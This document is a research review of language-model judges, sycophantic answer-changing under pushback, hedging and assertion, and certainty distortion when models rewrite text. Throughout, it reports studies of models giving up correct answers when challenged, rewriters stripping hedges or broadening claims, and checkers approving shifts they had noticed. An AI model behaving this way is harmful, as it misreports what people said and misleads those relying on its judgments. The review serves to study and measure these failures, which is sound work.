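Next, an advocate argued against itself, with only one side given the real arguments. That side won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. But the judges all decided the same 15 cases, so the results are not independent and the true probability is higher.

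A less direct test compared countries, since models probably know more US law than Irish law and so should be better at recognising a strong legal argument in a US case. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the choice of advocate affected the result more in US cases than in Irish ones. The differences between the three countries were significant in 13.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. They agreed on only 100, little better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the judges did. The judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The judges may have been responding to something that the graduates didn't value.

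None of these tests gave a judge the same argument in two styles, so they don't show how much of a strong advocate's advantage would remain after rewriting. Sharing the real arguments had only a small effect, so style may matter, but advocates also differ in which points they lead with and how many they make. Submissions that relied mainly on a law's wording did better than those that relied on its purpose, though this may only be because parties with weak cases resort to arguing from the law's purpose. A rewriter told to preserve meaning would not change any of these choices.

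### When changing an answer is a correction

A judge that resists all pushback will also resist correction when it is wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then received the message, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It wrote a reply of limited length before giving its final answer.

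When its reply was limited to 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its correct ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Lee also compared shorter and longer replies from Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2 7B. Both models corrected more errors in the longer replies, while the share of correct answers they abandoned changed less.

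Whether pushback helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is its initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of correct answers it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Pushback therefore raises accuracy only when initial accuracy *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Qwen3-4B with long replies started at 66%, below its threshold of 76%. In Tran's experiment, the empty challenge corrected 15% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers but made 60% of its correct ones wrong. This puts the threshold at 20%, and the model's accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%.

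Reply length may explain part of the contrast between the two studies. Tran's models gave short answers, and Tran does not rule out that step-by-step reconsideration could fix persistent errors. The type of question also matters, because a model that drops a wrong answer to a four-option question and picks one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time, while a random new answer to a trivia question is almost certainly wrong.

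When there are only two possible verdicts, reversing a wrong one always produces the right one, which makes pushback look more corrective than it is. A judge that reverses correct and incorrect verdicts equally often has a threshold of 50%, so pushback lowers its accuracy if it was right more than half the time. Dutta and Moharir's judges were only slightly more selective. In the first test, they reversed 54% of the verdicts that differed from human preferences and 45% of those that matched. These rates give a threshold of about 55%, and 68% of the original verdicts had matched, so the reversals reduced agreement overall.

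Ping and colleagues challenged only correct answers. When more than 40% of a model's written reasoning re-examined its own answer, it accepted the false claim about 77% of the time. This does not necessarily conflict with Lee's findings, because the models had no errors to fix. A model may also re-examine its earlier answer at length because it is already about to change it.

In Lee's experiments, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect with short replies. Adjusting its activations could stop it from abandoning correct answers, but this also stopped nearly all corrections of wrong ones. Lee used only one wording of the challenge and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so larger judges may behave differently.

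### Where the tendency comes from

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, a late stage in which a model learns to produce responses that people or other models rate more highly. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when challenged with SycEval's rebuttals.

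| Model | Pretraining (%) | Instruction tuning (%) | Preference training (%) | Final model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

The pretrained models, which had only learned to predict text, gave in most often. Preference training lowered the rate in two models and raised it by about three points in the third. Two other benchmarks measure agreement with users' opinions and flattery in personal advice. On these, sycophancy increased after pretraining, but most of the increase came before preference training.

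Pretrained models may score high because people often concede when corrected, so a model trained to continue text will predict a concession. Their scores are less reliable because they produced many malformed replies that the researchers had to filter out. Further training could also raise the rate. SmolLM3's rate fell to 24.5% at an intermediate stage, then more than doubled during instruction tuning, when the model learned from example requests and responses.

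This weakens the idea that preference training is the general cause, but it does not refute Suttle and Lillis's explanation of the Claude results. All three models are small, and none is a Claude model. Much of their instruction-tuning data also came from larger models that had undergone preference training, so the three could have picked up its effects from that data.

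## Which cues are part of what a statement means

A rewrite of the homeowner's statement must keep the claim that the flashing is at fault. It is less clear whether it must also keep "definitely", the twenty years' experience or the sentence about inspectors. That depends on what each phrase contributes to the statement's meaning, which philosophers and linguists still disagree about.

### Content and force

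The propositional content of a statement is the situation it describes. Its force is what the speaker does with that content, such as asserting it, asking about it or guessing at it. The logician Gottlob Frege stressed this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* illustrates it with the sentence "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who says this asserts the whole conditional but not that it is raining. "The flashing caused the leak", "Did the flashing cause the leak?" and "Suppose the flashing caused the leak" have the same content but different forces.

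The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed an influential way to model content in a 1978 paper, "Assertion". As Stalnaker, in *Assertion Revisited*, restates it, the content of a statement is the set of possible situations in which the statement is true. To assert it is to propose ruling out the situations in which it is false. Suppose the judge starts with three possible causes of the leak:

*s* = {flashing, skylight, burst pipe}

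If the judge accepts "The flashing caused the leak", the flashing is the only possible cause left. "The water got in at the flashing" rules out the same two causes, so it has the same content on this model, and a rewriter could use either wording.

The model doesn't capture how firmly someone backs a claim, because someone who guesses proposes to rule out the same possibilities as someone who asserts. Describing that difference requires the notion of force. Several philosophers hold that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it, or even as knowing it. On the account in *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020), a speaker who hedges signals a position weaker than knowledge, and so takes on less responsibility for the claim's truth.

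### Does "may" change what the contractor said?

The contractor wrote that the leak "may have come from the skylight". If "may" affects only the force of the statement, the contractor claimed that the leak came from the skylight but committed to that claim only weakly. If "may" is part of the content, the contractor made a different, weaker claim.

The idea that such words affect only force goes back at least to J. O. Urmson's 1952 work on parenthetical verbs, such as "I think" in "The leak came from the skylight, I think." Urmson held that some of these verbs serve to weaken the speaker's claim to truth. The linguist Michael Halliday later said much the same of "may", which he described as the speaker's own assessment, external to the content.

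The best evidence for this view is how people reply. Benton and van Elswyk imagine someone asking who left the party and hearing "Jane probably left the party." A natural objection is "That's false. Only Jack left the party." This denies that Jane left and isn't about probabilities. Similarly, a homeowner who answers the contractor with "That's false, it was the flashing" is disputing the source of the water, not the contractor's state of mind.

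Anna Papafragou gave the best argument for the opposite view in a 2006 paper, which Rett quotes at length in *On Modal Subjectivity*. If one speaker says "My grandfather is sick", another says "My grandfather may be sick", and the grandfather turns out to be healthy, most people would agree that only the first said something false. If "may" affected only force, both would have said the same false thing, one of them less firmly. Likewise, if a test showed that the skylight was watertight, the contractor could fairly reply, "I only said it may have been the skylight."

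Another argument for content uses the embedding test, which puts the disputed word inside an if-clause. Since nobody asserts an if-clause, a word that only adjusted the force of an assertion would have nothing to do there. Compare:

- If the leak came from the skylight, the contractor owes nothing.
- If the leak may have come from the skylight, the contractor owes nothing.

In the version with "may", a mere possibility excuses the contractor, so the word contributes to the content. "Definitely" also passes the test: "If the flashing definitely caused the leak, the contractor must pay" requires more proof than the same sentence without "definitely". A parenthetical "I think" fails the test, because in "If the leak came from the skylight, I think, the contractor owes nothing", the speaker is hedging the whole conditional rather than the part about the skylight.

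Some embedded uses of "may" do sound odd. Papafragou finds "If Paul may get drunk, I'll be mad at him" strange but "If Paul may get drunk, I am not coming to the party" fine, and argues that "may" resists embedding when it expresses only the speaker's own uncertainty. Rett doubts this, and a simpler explanation is that people get angry with Paul for being drunk, not for the possibility that he will be. *Embedding epistemic modals in English* found that in naturally occurring language, words like "may" and "might" do embed, though less freely than other modal verbs. It concludes that they have content but may need special conditions to embed.

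### What kind of content "may" has

*Epistemic Modals* (Yalcin, 2007) shows that if "may" is part of the content, it does not quite describe what the speaker knows. "The leak may have come from the skylight" therefore does not mean exactly "For all I know, the leak came from the skylight." We can make sense of "Suppose it is not raining and, for all I know, it is raining", because people are often ignorant of the weather, but "Suppose it is not raining and it might be raining" sounds incoherent. If "might" just described the speaker's ignorance, both sentences should be equally easy to understand.

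Yalcin proposes instead that "might" and "may" place a condition on a body of information, represented as the set *s* of possibilities that it leaves open:

- *s* accepts "*p*" if *p* is true in every possibility in *s*.
- *s* accepts "may *p*" if *p* is true in at least one possibility in *s*.

With three possible causes in *s*, a judge can accept the contractor's statement without ruling any of them out, since it only requires that the skylight remain possible. Without "may", the statement would rule out the flashing and the burst pipe. Dorr and Hawthorne disagree with Yalcin's account. In *Embedding Epistemic Modals*, they defend the traditional view that words like "may" express propositions about what some person or group knows, and they explain the odd sentences another way.

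On the traditional view, "For all the contractor knows, the leak came from the skylight" could be an acceptable rewrite. On Yalcin's view, this rewrite changes a statement about the possible causes into one about the contractor.

Yalcin's framework also suggests a difference between "may" and "definitely". If "definitely *p*" requires *p* to be true in every possibility in *s*, then *s* accepts it exactly when it accepts plain "*p*". "Definitely" would then add nothing to the content of the homeowner's accusation, whereas "may" makes a large difference to the contractor's. "Definitely *p*" and "*p*" would still differ after "not", since "not definitely the flashing" leaves the flashing on the list and "not the flashing" removes it. This reading is probably too simple, because it would also make the two equivalent in if-clauses, where "definitely" seemed to require more proof.

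### The question being answered

Both sides have good evidence, which is easier to explain if the same word can hedge a claim in some uses and be part of its content in others. Stalnaker suggested this in 1970, and van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* develops it into a theory. In this theory, words like "may", "probably" and "I think" are hedges when the claim they modify is enough to answer the question, but they are part of the answer when the question is about what is possible, probable or believed.

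Consider two questions that the judge might put to the contractor:

- "What caused the leak?" The contractor replies, "It may have been the skylight." The skylight is the answer, and "may" hedges it.
- "Could the skylight have caused the leak?" The contractor replies, "Yes, it may have." The answer is that this is possible, and the contractor gives it without hedging.

Van Elswyk tests for hedging by putting "I don't know, but" in front of the reply. "I don't know, but it may have been the skylight" is a sensible answer to the first question but a strange one to the second, because there the speaker denies having an answer and then gives one. Roberts likewise holds that a reply will not normally address the evidence behind a "may" unless that evidence is under discussion.

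This account explains both the replies and the embedding test, and it seems the most useful one for a dispute. If the homeowner has to prove that the flashing was at fault, the contractor might only need to show that another cause was possible, and "may" is then essential to the defence. If the judge wants to know where the water came in, "may" is a hedge. A rewriter therefore cannot tell which role the word has without knowing what the judge is deciding.

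### Three standards of sameness

An instruction to preserve meaning could set any of three standards, each stricter than the one before:

- **Same claim:** the rewrite says the same thing about the matter in dispute, which here is the roof and the cause of the leak.
- **Same strength:** the rewrite also keeps how firmly the speaker backs each of those claims.
- **Everything asserted:** the rewrite keeps every claim at its original strength, including claims about the speaker and other people.

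Priest's instruction sets the strictest standard because it covered certainty as well as facts. The rules for neutralising peer reviews can meet only the same-claim standard because they forbid hedges. They would fail even that standard when the dispute is about whether something is possible.

The strength of an assertion is part of its meaning as well as its style. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a hedge changes which attitudes a listener is entitled to form and reduces the speaker's responsibility. If a rewriter deleted the contractor's hedges, the contractor would become answerable for a claim they had avoided making.

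"Everything asserted" has to include asides, because the homeowner mentions the credential only in an introductory phrase. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it, and the usual test for one is whether it survives when the sentence is negated. "As a structural engineer, I can't tell you what caused the leak" still implies that the speaker is an engineer, so by this test the credential is closer to a presupposition than to an assertion in the narrow sense. But the homeowner still vouches for it. If they had no engineering qualification, they would have told the judge something false, even if they were right about the flashing.

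The table applies the three standards to the two statements. "Stays" means that the rewrite must keep the phrase or an equivalent.

| Phrase | Same claim | Same strength | Everything asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As a structural engineer with twenty years' experience" | Can go | Can go | Stays |
| "I can tell you" | Can go | Can go | Can go |
| "the leak was [...] caused by the contractor's flashing" | Stays | Stays | Stays |
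| "definitely" | Can go | Stays | Stays |
| "Any competent inspector would agree" | Can go | Can go | Stays |
| "I think" | Can go | Stays | Stays |
| "may" | Depends on the question | Stays | Stays |
| "the leak [...] come from the skylight" | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| "which was already cracked" | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The credential is a separate claim, and its truth doesn't depend on what happened to the roof. It may be a reason to believe the accusation, but the accusation is equally strong without it, so only the strictest standard requires a rewrite to keep it.

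"I can tell you" is a matter of tone. It makes the homeowner sound authoritative but adds nothing of substance to the credential and the accusation. Tone also includes politeness, indignation and the choice between "but" and "and". Frege noted that swapping those two words doesn't change whether a sentence is true, although "but" suggests a contrast. All three standards let a rewriter change tone.

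The contractor's "I think" and "may" together express a single degree of doubt. Van Elswyk points out that when someone answers "Which plant wilted?" with "I think the monstera might have", we hear one hedged answer, not a report of the speaker's beliefs about possibilities. A rewriter could therefore replace both hedges with one that expresses the same degree of doubt. The contractor mentions the crack in the skylight without hedging, so a rewriter should not add a hedge there.

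Under the same-claim standard, with the judge asking what caused the leak, the statements could become:

> The contractor's flashing caused the leak.

> The leak came from the skylight, which was already cracked.

The parties now sound equally sure, but only because the rewriter has made the contractor more certain. Under the everything-asserted standard, they could become:

> I am a structural engineer with twenty years' experience. The contractor's flashing definitely caused the leak. Any competent inspector would reach the same conclusion.

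> It is possible that the leak came from the skylight, which was already cracked.

This homeowner has lost almost nothing. The credential is arguably more prominent than before, because it now has a sentence to itself.

### How much "definitely" adds

Whether a rewriter can drop "definitely" without weakening the accusation depends on how strong a bare assertion is. Van Elswyk and many other philosophers hold that a bare assertion signals knowledge. One reason is that "I don't know, but the skylight leaked" sounds contradictory, while "I don't know, but I think the skylight leaked" does not. Another is that "How do you know?" is a natural response to "The skylight leaked" but an odd one to "The skylight leaked, I think." Vollet argues in *Certainty and Assertion* for a stricter requirement, that proper assertion requires certainty, with the standard for certainty varying by context.

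If either view is right, "definitely" adds little to a claim that the homeowner has already presented as known or certain, so deleting it loses much less than deleting a hedge. This would fit Brown and colleagues' experiment with Sonnet, in which "definitely" made a note slightly more persuasive than the bare version and "possibly" made it much less so. But some philosophers dispute the evidence that bare assertions signal knowledge, and "definitely" may still indicate that the homeowner has considered and rejected other causes. The same-strength standard should therefore protect "definitely", even if deleting it would usually lose little.

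### Hard cases

**"I am certain" and "certainly".** "I am certain that the flashing caused the leak" is about the speaker's mind, and it could be true even if the flashing were sound. "It is certain that the flashing caused the leak" sounds more like a claim about the evidence. Vollet distinguishes the first kind of certainty, subjective, from the second, epistemic, and both from knowledge. "Certainly, the flashing caused the leak" is harder to classify. Maché (2021) reports in *Constraining the Identification of Epistemic Judges Across Different Syntactic Categories* that the linguists John Lyons and Kees Hengeveld take adverbs like "certainly" to express the speaker's own commitment, unlike the corresponding adjectives.

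The same-claim standard reduces all three to "The flashing caused the leak." Under the same-strength standard, a rewriter may swap one for another if they sound equally firm. The strictest standard keeps "I am certain" as a fact about the homeowner, which could matter if the judge had to decide whether the homeowner made the accusation in good faith.

**"I know"** implies that what follows is true, whereas people can be certain of something false. "I know the flashing caused the leak" therefore implies that the flashing did cause it, and a rewrite keeps that claim under every standard. If a bare assertion already signals knowledge, dropping "I know" doesn't weaken it. Benton and van Elswyk observe that the phrase sounds redundant when added to the end of a sentence, as in "Jane left the party, I know." The two claims still differ slightly, because a homeowner who guessed correctly that the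 flashing was to blame would be right about the leak but wrong to claim knowledge. Under the strictest standard, the rewrite therefore keeps "I know".

An endorsement such as "any competent inspector would agree" is a factual claim about other people, though it may sound like another way of saying "definitely". The judge could test it by asking several inspectors, although the homeowner might dismiss any who disagreed as incompetent.

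An endorsement from a real person can be harder to remove. Suppose the homeowner had written only, "An inspector told me the flashing caused the leak." In van Elswyk's theory, such a report can be a hedge, because it offers an answer without signalling that the speaker knows it is true. If a rewriter deleted the inspector, the homeowner would be asserting outright what they had only passed on. This would make their claim stronger, so even the same-strength standard requires the rewriter to keep the endorsement.

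Rewriting statements in the third person can weaken them. "The homeowner states that the flashing caused the leak" no longer presents the accusation as something the writer knows. A rewriter that treated both parties this way would not obviously favour either, but it could make both sound less sure.

Technical vocabulary can imply expertise that the writer doesn't claim. A homeowner who writes that "the counterflashing had pulled out of the mortar joint" sounds like someone in the building trade. A reader who concluded that the homeowner was a builder might be mistaken, but the homeowner would have said nothing false. No standard requires a rewriter to preserve that impression, so it could replace "counterflashing" with "the metal strip that covers the top edge of the flashing."

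The rewriter has to keep the detail itself, because it identifies exactly what failed. Restyling can therefore hide only some of a writer's expertise, since experts often show theirs by knowing which details to mention. This is a practical concern because evidence from Mammen and colleagues suggests that models may represent expert prose and expert titles in partly the same way.

**Precise figures.** "The gap was 14 millimetres wide" suggests that someone measured it carefully, so a judge might find the speaker more credible. But the figure is content, because it rules out a gap of 5 millimetres or 30. "There was a small gap" rules out much less, and it could wrongly suggest that the homeowner didn't know the width. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences. If someone asks where John spends the summer and hears "Somewhere in Canada", they will assume the speaker doesn't know exactly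 where. All three standards keep the figure.

They also keep "about" in "about 14 millimetres". Van Elswyk distinguishes words that make the content less exact, such as "sorta" and "kinda", from hedges that weaken the speaker's commitment to it. "About" is the first kind of word, so a rewriter that deleted every word expressing vagueness or doubt would change the stated measurement.

**Repetition.** If the homeowner says three times that the flashing caused the leak, the second and third statements rule out nothing that the first didn't. In Stalnaker's model, asserting what everyone already accepts is an attempt to do something already done. A rewriter can therefore state the claim once under any of the three standards, unless a later version adds a detail. The homeowner hasn't said they are any surer than before, which they could easily do by adding "definitely", even if repetition is a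 way of insisting and insisting is firmer than merely asserting.

### What no faithful rewrite can remove

Under every standard, a rewrite must keep the accusation, the facts offered to support it, any exact figures and, in a challenge to a verdict, the alternative answer. Whether it must keep other cues depends on how much it is supposed to preserve. A rewrite meant to preserve each party's certainty cannot remove "definitely" or "I think". A rewrite meant to preserve everything a party asserted must keep the homeowner's twenty years of experience and the claim about inspectors. A dispute system could still delete them, but it would then be withholding part of the homeowner's statement rather than restyling it.

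This result describes what a rewriter would have to keep to be faithful to a statement's meaning. It does not yet show what any language model keeps, and a model told to preserve meaning may keep either more or less.

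## How rewriting models change stated certainty

Language models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they paraphrase it, and most models raise certainty more often than they lower it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "certainty distortion" for a change in how certain a text sounds after a rewrite meant to preserve its meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist gave lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone, and Qwen3's paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

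Removing the hedges would turn "I think the leak may have come from the skylight" into "The leak came from the skylight." If the question being judged is what caused the leak, this rewrite meets the same-claim standard but fails the same-strength standard, because it states the cause with more certainty.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Let *c*(*x*) be how certain a text *x* sounds, from 0 to 1. The change from an original *x*ₒ to a model's rewrite *x*ₘ is:

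δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds surer than the original. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. The size of the change doesn't affect the rate, so turning "may" into "probably" counts as much as turning it into "definitely".

Estimating *c* is the hard part. Older classifiers score one text at a time, and they gave almost everything a high score, so they missed moderate changes. Belem and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4-mini compare each original with its rewrite, without labelling which was which. It chose from five options ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", then chose again with the texts in the opposite order. If its two answers favoured different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

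To check this measure, 129 people compared 240 pairs on the same scale. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the people's average, while a typical person's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The model therefore matches the consensus better than a single reader would. But when readers disagree this much, many would probably not notice some of the changes the measure counts.

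### How often certainty changes, and in which direction

Belem and colleagues used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased each sentence and also rewrote it for a new audience, either in the style of The New York Times or in simple language for a patient. The table gives the rates of certainty distortion.

| Model | Science, paraphrase (%) | Science, news style (%) | X-rays, paraphrase (%) | X-rays, simplified (%) | Average (%) |
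|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 38 | 44 | 26 | 13 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 75 | 29 | 20 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60 | 75 | 24 | 27 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 58 | 31 | 18 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 69 | 38 | 26 | 49 |

The paraphrases are the closest to neutral restyling, because the prompt gave the models no reason to change the tone. News style tends to be firmer, and when writing in it, Claude and Gemini often dropped hedges and chose stronger verbs such as "discovered". By the same measure, real news stories about these findings differed in certainty from the originals only 24% of the time, though this comparison is rough because journalists had other information and aims.

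Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both the scientific and the X-ray sentences. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama more often lowered it.

Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of sentences, compared with 75% for Haiku. The full GPT-5.4 changed 46%, slightly more than the nano version, but only about a third of its changes increased certainty. Switching a dispute system to another rewriting model could therefore reverse the direction of its errors.

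The direction of the changes depended on how certain the original was, which is the most useful result for a dispute. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences and lowered that of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. The contractor's hedged statement is the kind that rewriting changes most. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a sentence near either end of the scale has little room to move further toward that end. But the two groups were the same size, so these limits alone do not explain why increases were more common.

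On the scientific findings, Belem and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's beliefs and its changes to certainty (a correlation of about −0.1). If a model did make the claims it already believed sound more certain, its rewriting would favour whichever party it agreed with.

### Repeated rewriting

Several models may rewrite a party's statement before anyone decides the case. The homeowner might polish it with a chatbot, the dispute system might summarise it, and another model might then restyle the summary. Belem and colleagues imitated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions.

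Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed about the same. On the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words as the scientific ones, so there may have been more left for later paraphrases to remove.

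Some hedges may disappear before the text reaches a dispute system. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words stayed level. This is consistent with models removing authors' hedges, but authors may also have changed how they write.

### Hedges in whole documents

*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents. A rule-based program found 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" and sorted them into five levels of certainty, from definite absence to conditions that a doctor only planned to check for. The models then summarised the documents for clinicians or rewrote them for patients. When the new text still mentioned the condition, it kept the original level in only 34% to 46% of cases. In 38% to 45% it dropped the qualifier and stated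 the condition as definite, and in about 2% it hedged more than the original.

In their own test on whole X-ray reports, Belem and colleagues found far lower rates of distortion, from 2% to 5%. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Du, Lu and Qu counted only phrases that contained one of their markers, and they favoured documents with many kinds of marker. Belem and colleagues averaged over all the sentences in a report, many of which may have had no hedge.

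Both measures also have weaknesses. Human reviewers found that the rule-based program was right about 82% of the time, and more than a third of its phrases were denials such as "no pneumonia" rather than hedges. Belem and colleagues did not check their document-level measure against human readers. Still, the rate per hedge seems more relevant to the leak, because the contractor's case depends entirely on one hedged claim.

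In their versions for patients, the models also kept only 33% to 48% of the marked conditions, despite an instruction to preserve the meaning. Such losses would be unacceptable in a dispute system.

### Claims that grow in scope

A rewrite can strengthen a claim without touching its hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

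- A result about the people studied becomes a statement about a whole category of people.
- A past-tense result moves into the present tense.
- A finding becomes a recommendation.

Twenty of 100 medical abstracts already had a conclusion of this broader kind. Between 46% and 93% of summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had one, depending on the model and prompt. (The paper's headline range of 26% to 73% is the increase over the abstracts' 20%, in percentage points.) For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, although 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had broad conclusions, twice the share in the abstracts.

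In the leak dispute, a rewriter might turn "Water came in at the flashing during the March storm" into "The flashing lets water in." The homeowner now alleges a lasting defect instead of a single incident, so the rewrite fails even the same-claim standard. A check that only compared hedges and boosters would miss this change because the rewrite adds no booster.

### Instructions to preserve certainty

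Belem and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve the meaning, then also to add nothing unsupported, and finally also not to shift the certainty. Averaged over the five models, the share of rewritten scientific sentences whose certainty changed in either direction fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news style. Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias, making increases and decreases about equally common.

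In Du, Lu and Qu's test, a similar instruction raised the share of phrases that kept their level of certainty to 56–63% in summaries, but only to 43–48% in versions for patients. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level 78% of the time. The models seem better at recognising hedges than at keeping them, so a separate check might catch errors that remain despite the instruction.

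A general request for accuracy can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. Studies conflict on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Setting it to zero lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but Belem and colleagues found that it made models distort certainty more, mostly by raising it. Broadening a claim and stating it with more certainty are different errors, so a setting that reduces one may not reduce the other.

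Priest told the rewriter to preserve strength and certainty, then had two other models audit 150 of the standardised complaints. At least one auditor reported a change that could affect the remedy in an estimated 6.5% of cases, and both did in 0.2%. These figures are far below 40%, probably in large part because the audit counted only changes that an auditor judged could alter the outcome, not every difference in how the text sounded.

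### When a checking model approves the change

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether a checking model notices when a rewrite changes the strength of a claim. Kaliutau planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", "some" to "all" or "roughly" to "exactly". The checker then compared the altered passage with the original under three conditions:

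- Bare: the passage contained only the planted change.
- Rewrite: another model reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word.
- Checklist: the passage was the same as in the rewrite condition, but the checker also had instructions to look for changes in qualifications, possibility, frequency, scope and causality.

Every altered passage should have failed. The table shows how many the checkers approved.

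| Checker | Bare | Rewrite | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

Among passages with usable answers in both conditions, the wider rewrite raised false approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. The checklist then cut them by 24 to 76 points.

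Some checkers mentioned the change but approved the passage anyway. DeepSeek described a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and still called the passage a faithful paraphrase. With the basic prompt, checkers judged only whether the passage preserved the meaning, which a model could take to mean the gist. The checklist may have worked mainly by setting a stricter standard.

A review of 24 rewrites found a possible change of meaning besides the planted one in 20 of them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the surrounding wording. If anything, the extra changes gave the checkers more reason to reject. Kaliutau also did not test the checklist on good paraphrases. The acceptable passages were just the originals with a heading added, and GLM rejected 8 of 77 of those when using the checklist. A checker that rejected every real paraphrase would also have caught all the planted changes,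 so the experiment does not show how often the checklist would lead checkers to reject good paraphrases.

None of these experiments used statements from disputes. Kaliutau cites *Epistemic Erosion* (Nnamdi et al., 2026) as evidence that rewriting also shifts certainty in legal text.

### What this could do to two parties

In these studies, models rewrote single texts and no judge chose between two sides, so any conclusion about disputes is an inference.

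A rewriter that deletes hedges such as "I think" and "may" could help a careful contractor by removing their disadvantage before a judge that prefers bare assertions when the cases are otherwise equal, as GPT-4o-mini did. But it also misreports what the contractor said, and the judge can no longer tell how strong the contractor considers the evidence.

Uneven hardening would create a new bias. Suppose both parties hedge equally, and the rewriter hardens each statement independently with probability *r*. The chance that it hardens exactly one of them is:

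2*r*(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.4, the chance that the rewriter makes only one of two equally cautious parties sound surer is 48%. If *r* is between 0.5 and 0.75, as it was for most of the models when they rewrote cautious scientific sentences, the chance is between 38% and 50%. A judge that used assertiveness as a tie-breaker would then favour whichever party the rewriter had made sound surer.

An instruction that balances increases and decreases in stated certainty on average would not solve this, because each verdict depends on a single pair of rewrites. Rewriting both statements in one prompt might make the changes more even, but none of these studies tested that.

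The unevenness could also be systematic. The models changed X-ray sentences less often than scientific ones, so a party whose writing resembles a technical report might keep more of their hedges than an opponent whose writing doesn't.

### Tests of restyling before judging

No published experiment seems to have tested whether restyling statements that sound certain or claim expertise makes a judge defer to them less. Nor does anyone seem to have tested restyled statements that keep the speaker's credentials. Three studies come close.

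Priest measured decisions after restyling, but varied the writer's apparent social background. The restyling removed nearly all the grammatical differences between social groups but only about half the vocabulary differences. An engineer's vocabulary might likewise survive a rewrite that deleted the engineer's stated credential.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined how judges' preference for their own answers changed when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both competing answers in the same style. Llama-3.1-8B's bias towards its own answers fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4% to 5.9%. Some bias remained, perhaps because the judges preferred the content of their own answers as well as the style. However, the rewrites were in "attractive" and "humorous" styles, which no dispute system would use.

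Li and colleagues found that making a paper's vocabulary and sentences simpler or more sophisticated changed its average score by less than 0.02 points, a small fraction of the drop caused by more cautious claims. A rewriting model that simplified the wording but kept the strength of every claim would therefore probably leave most of the effect of confident claims on scores in place, on average.

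### The missing experiment

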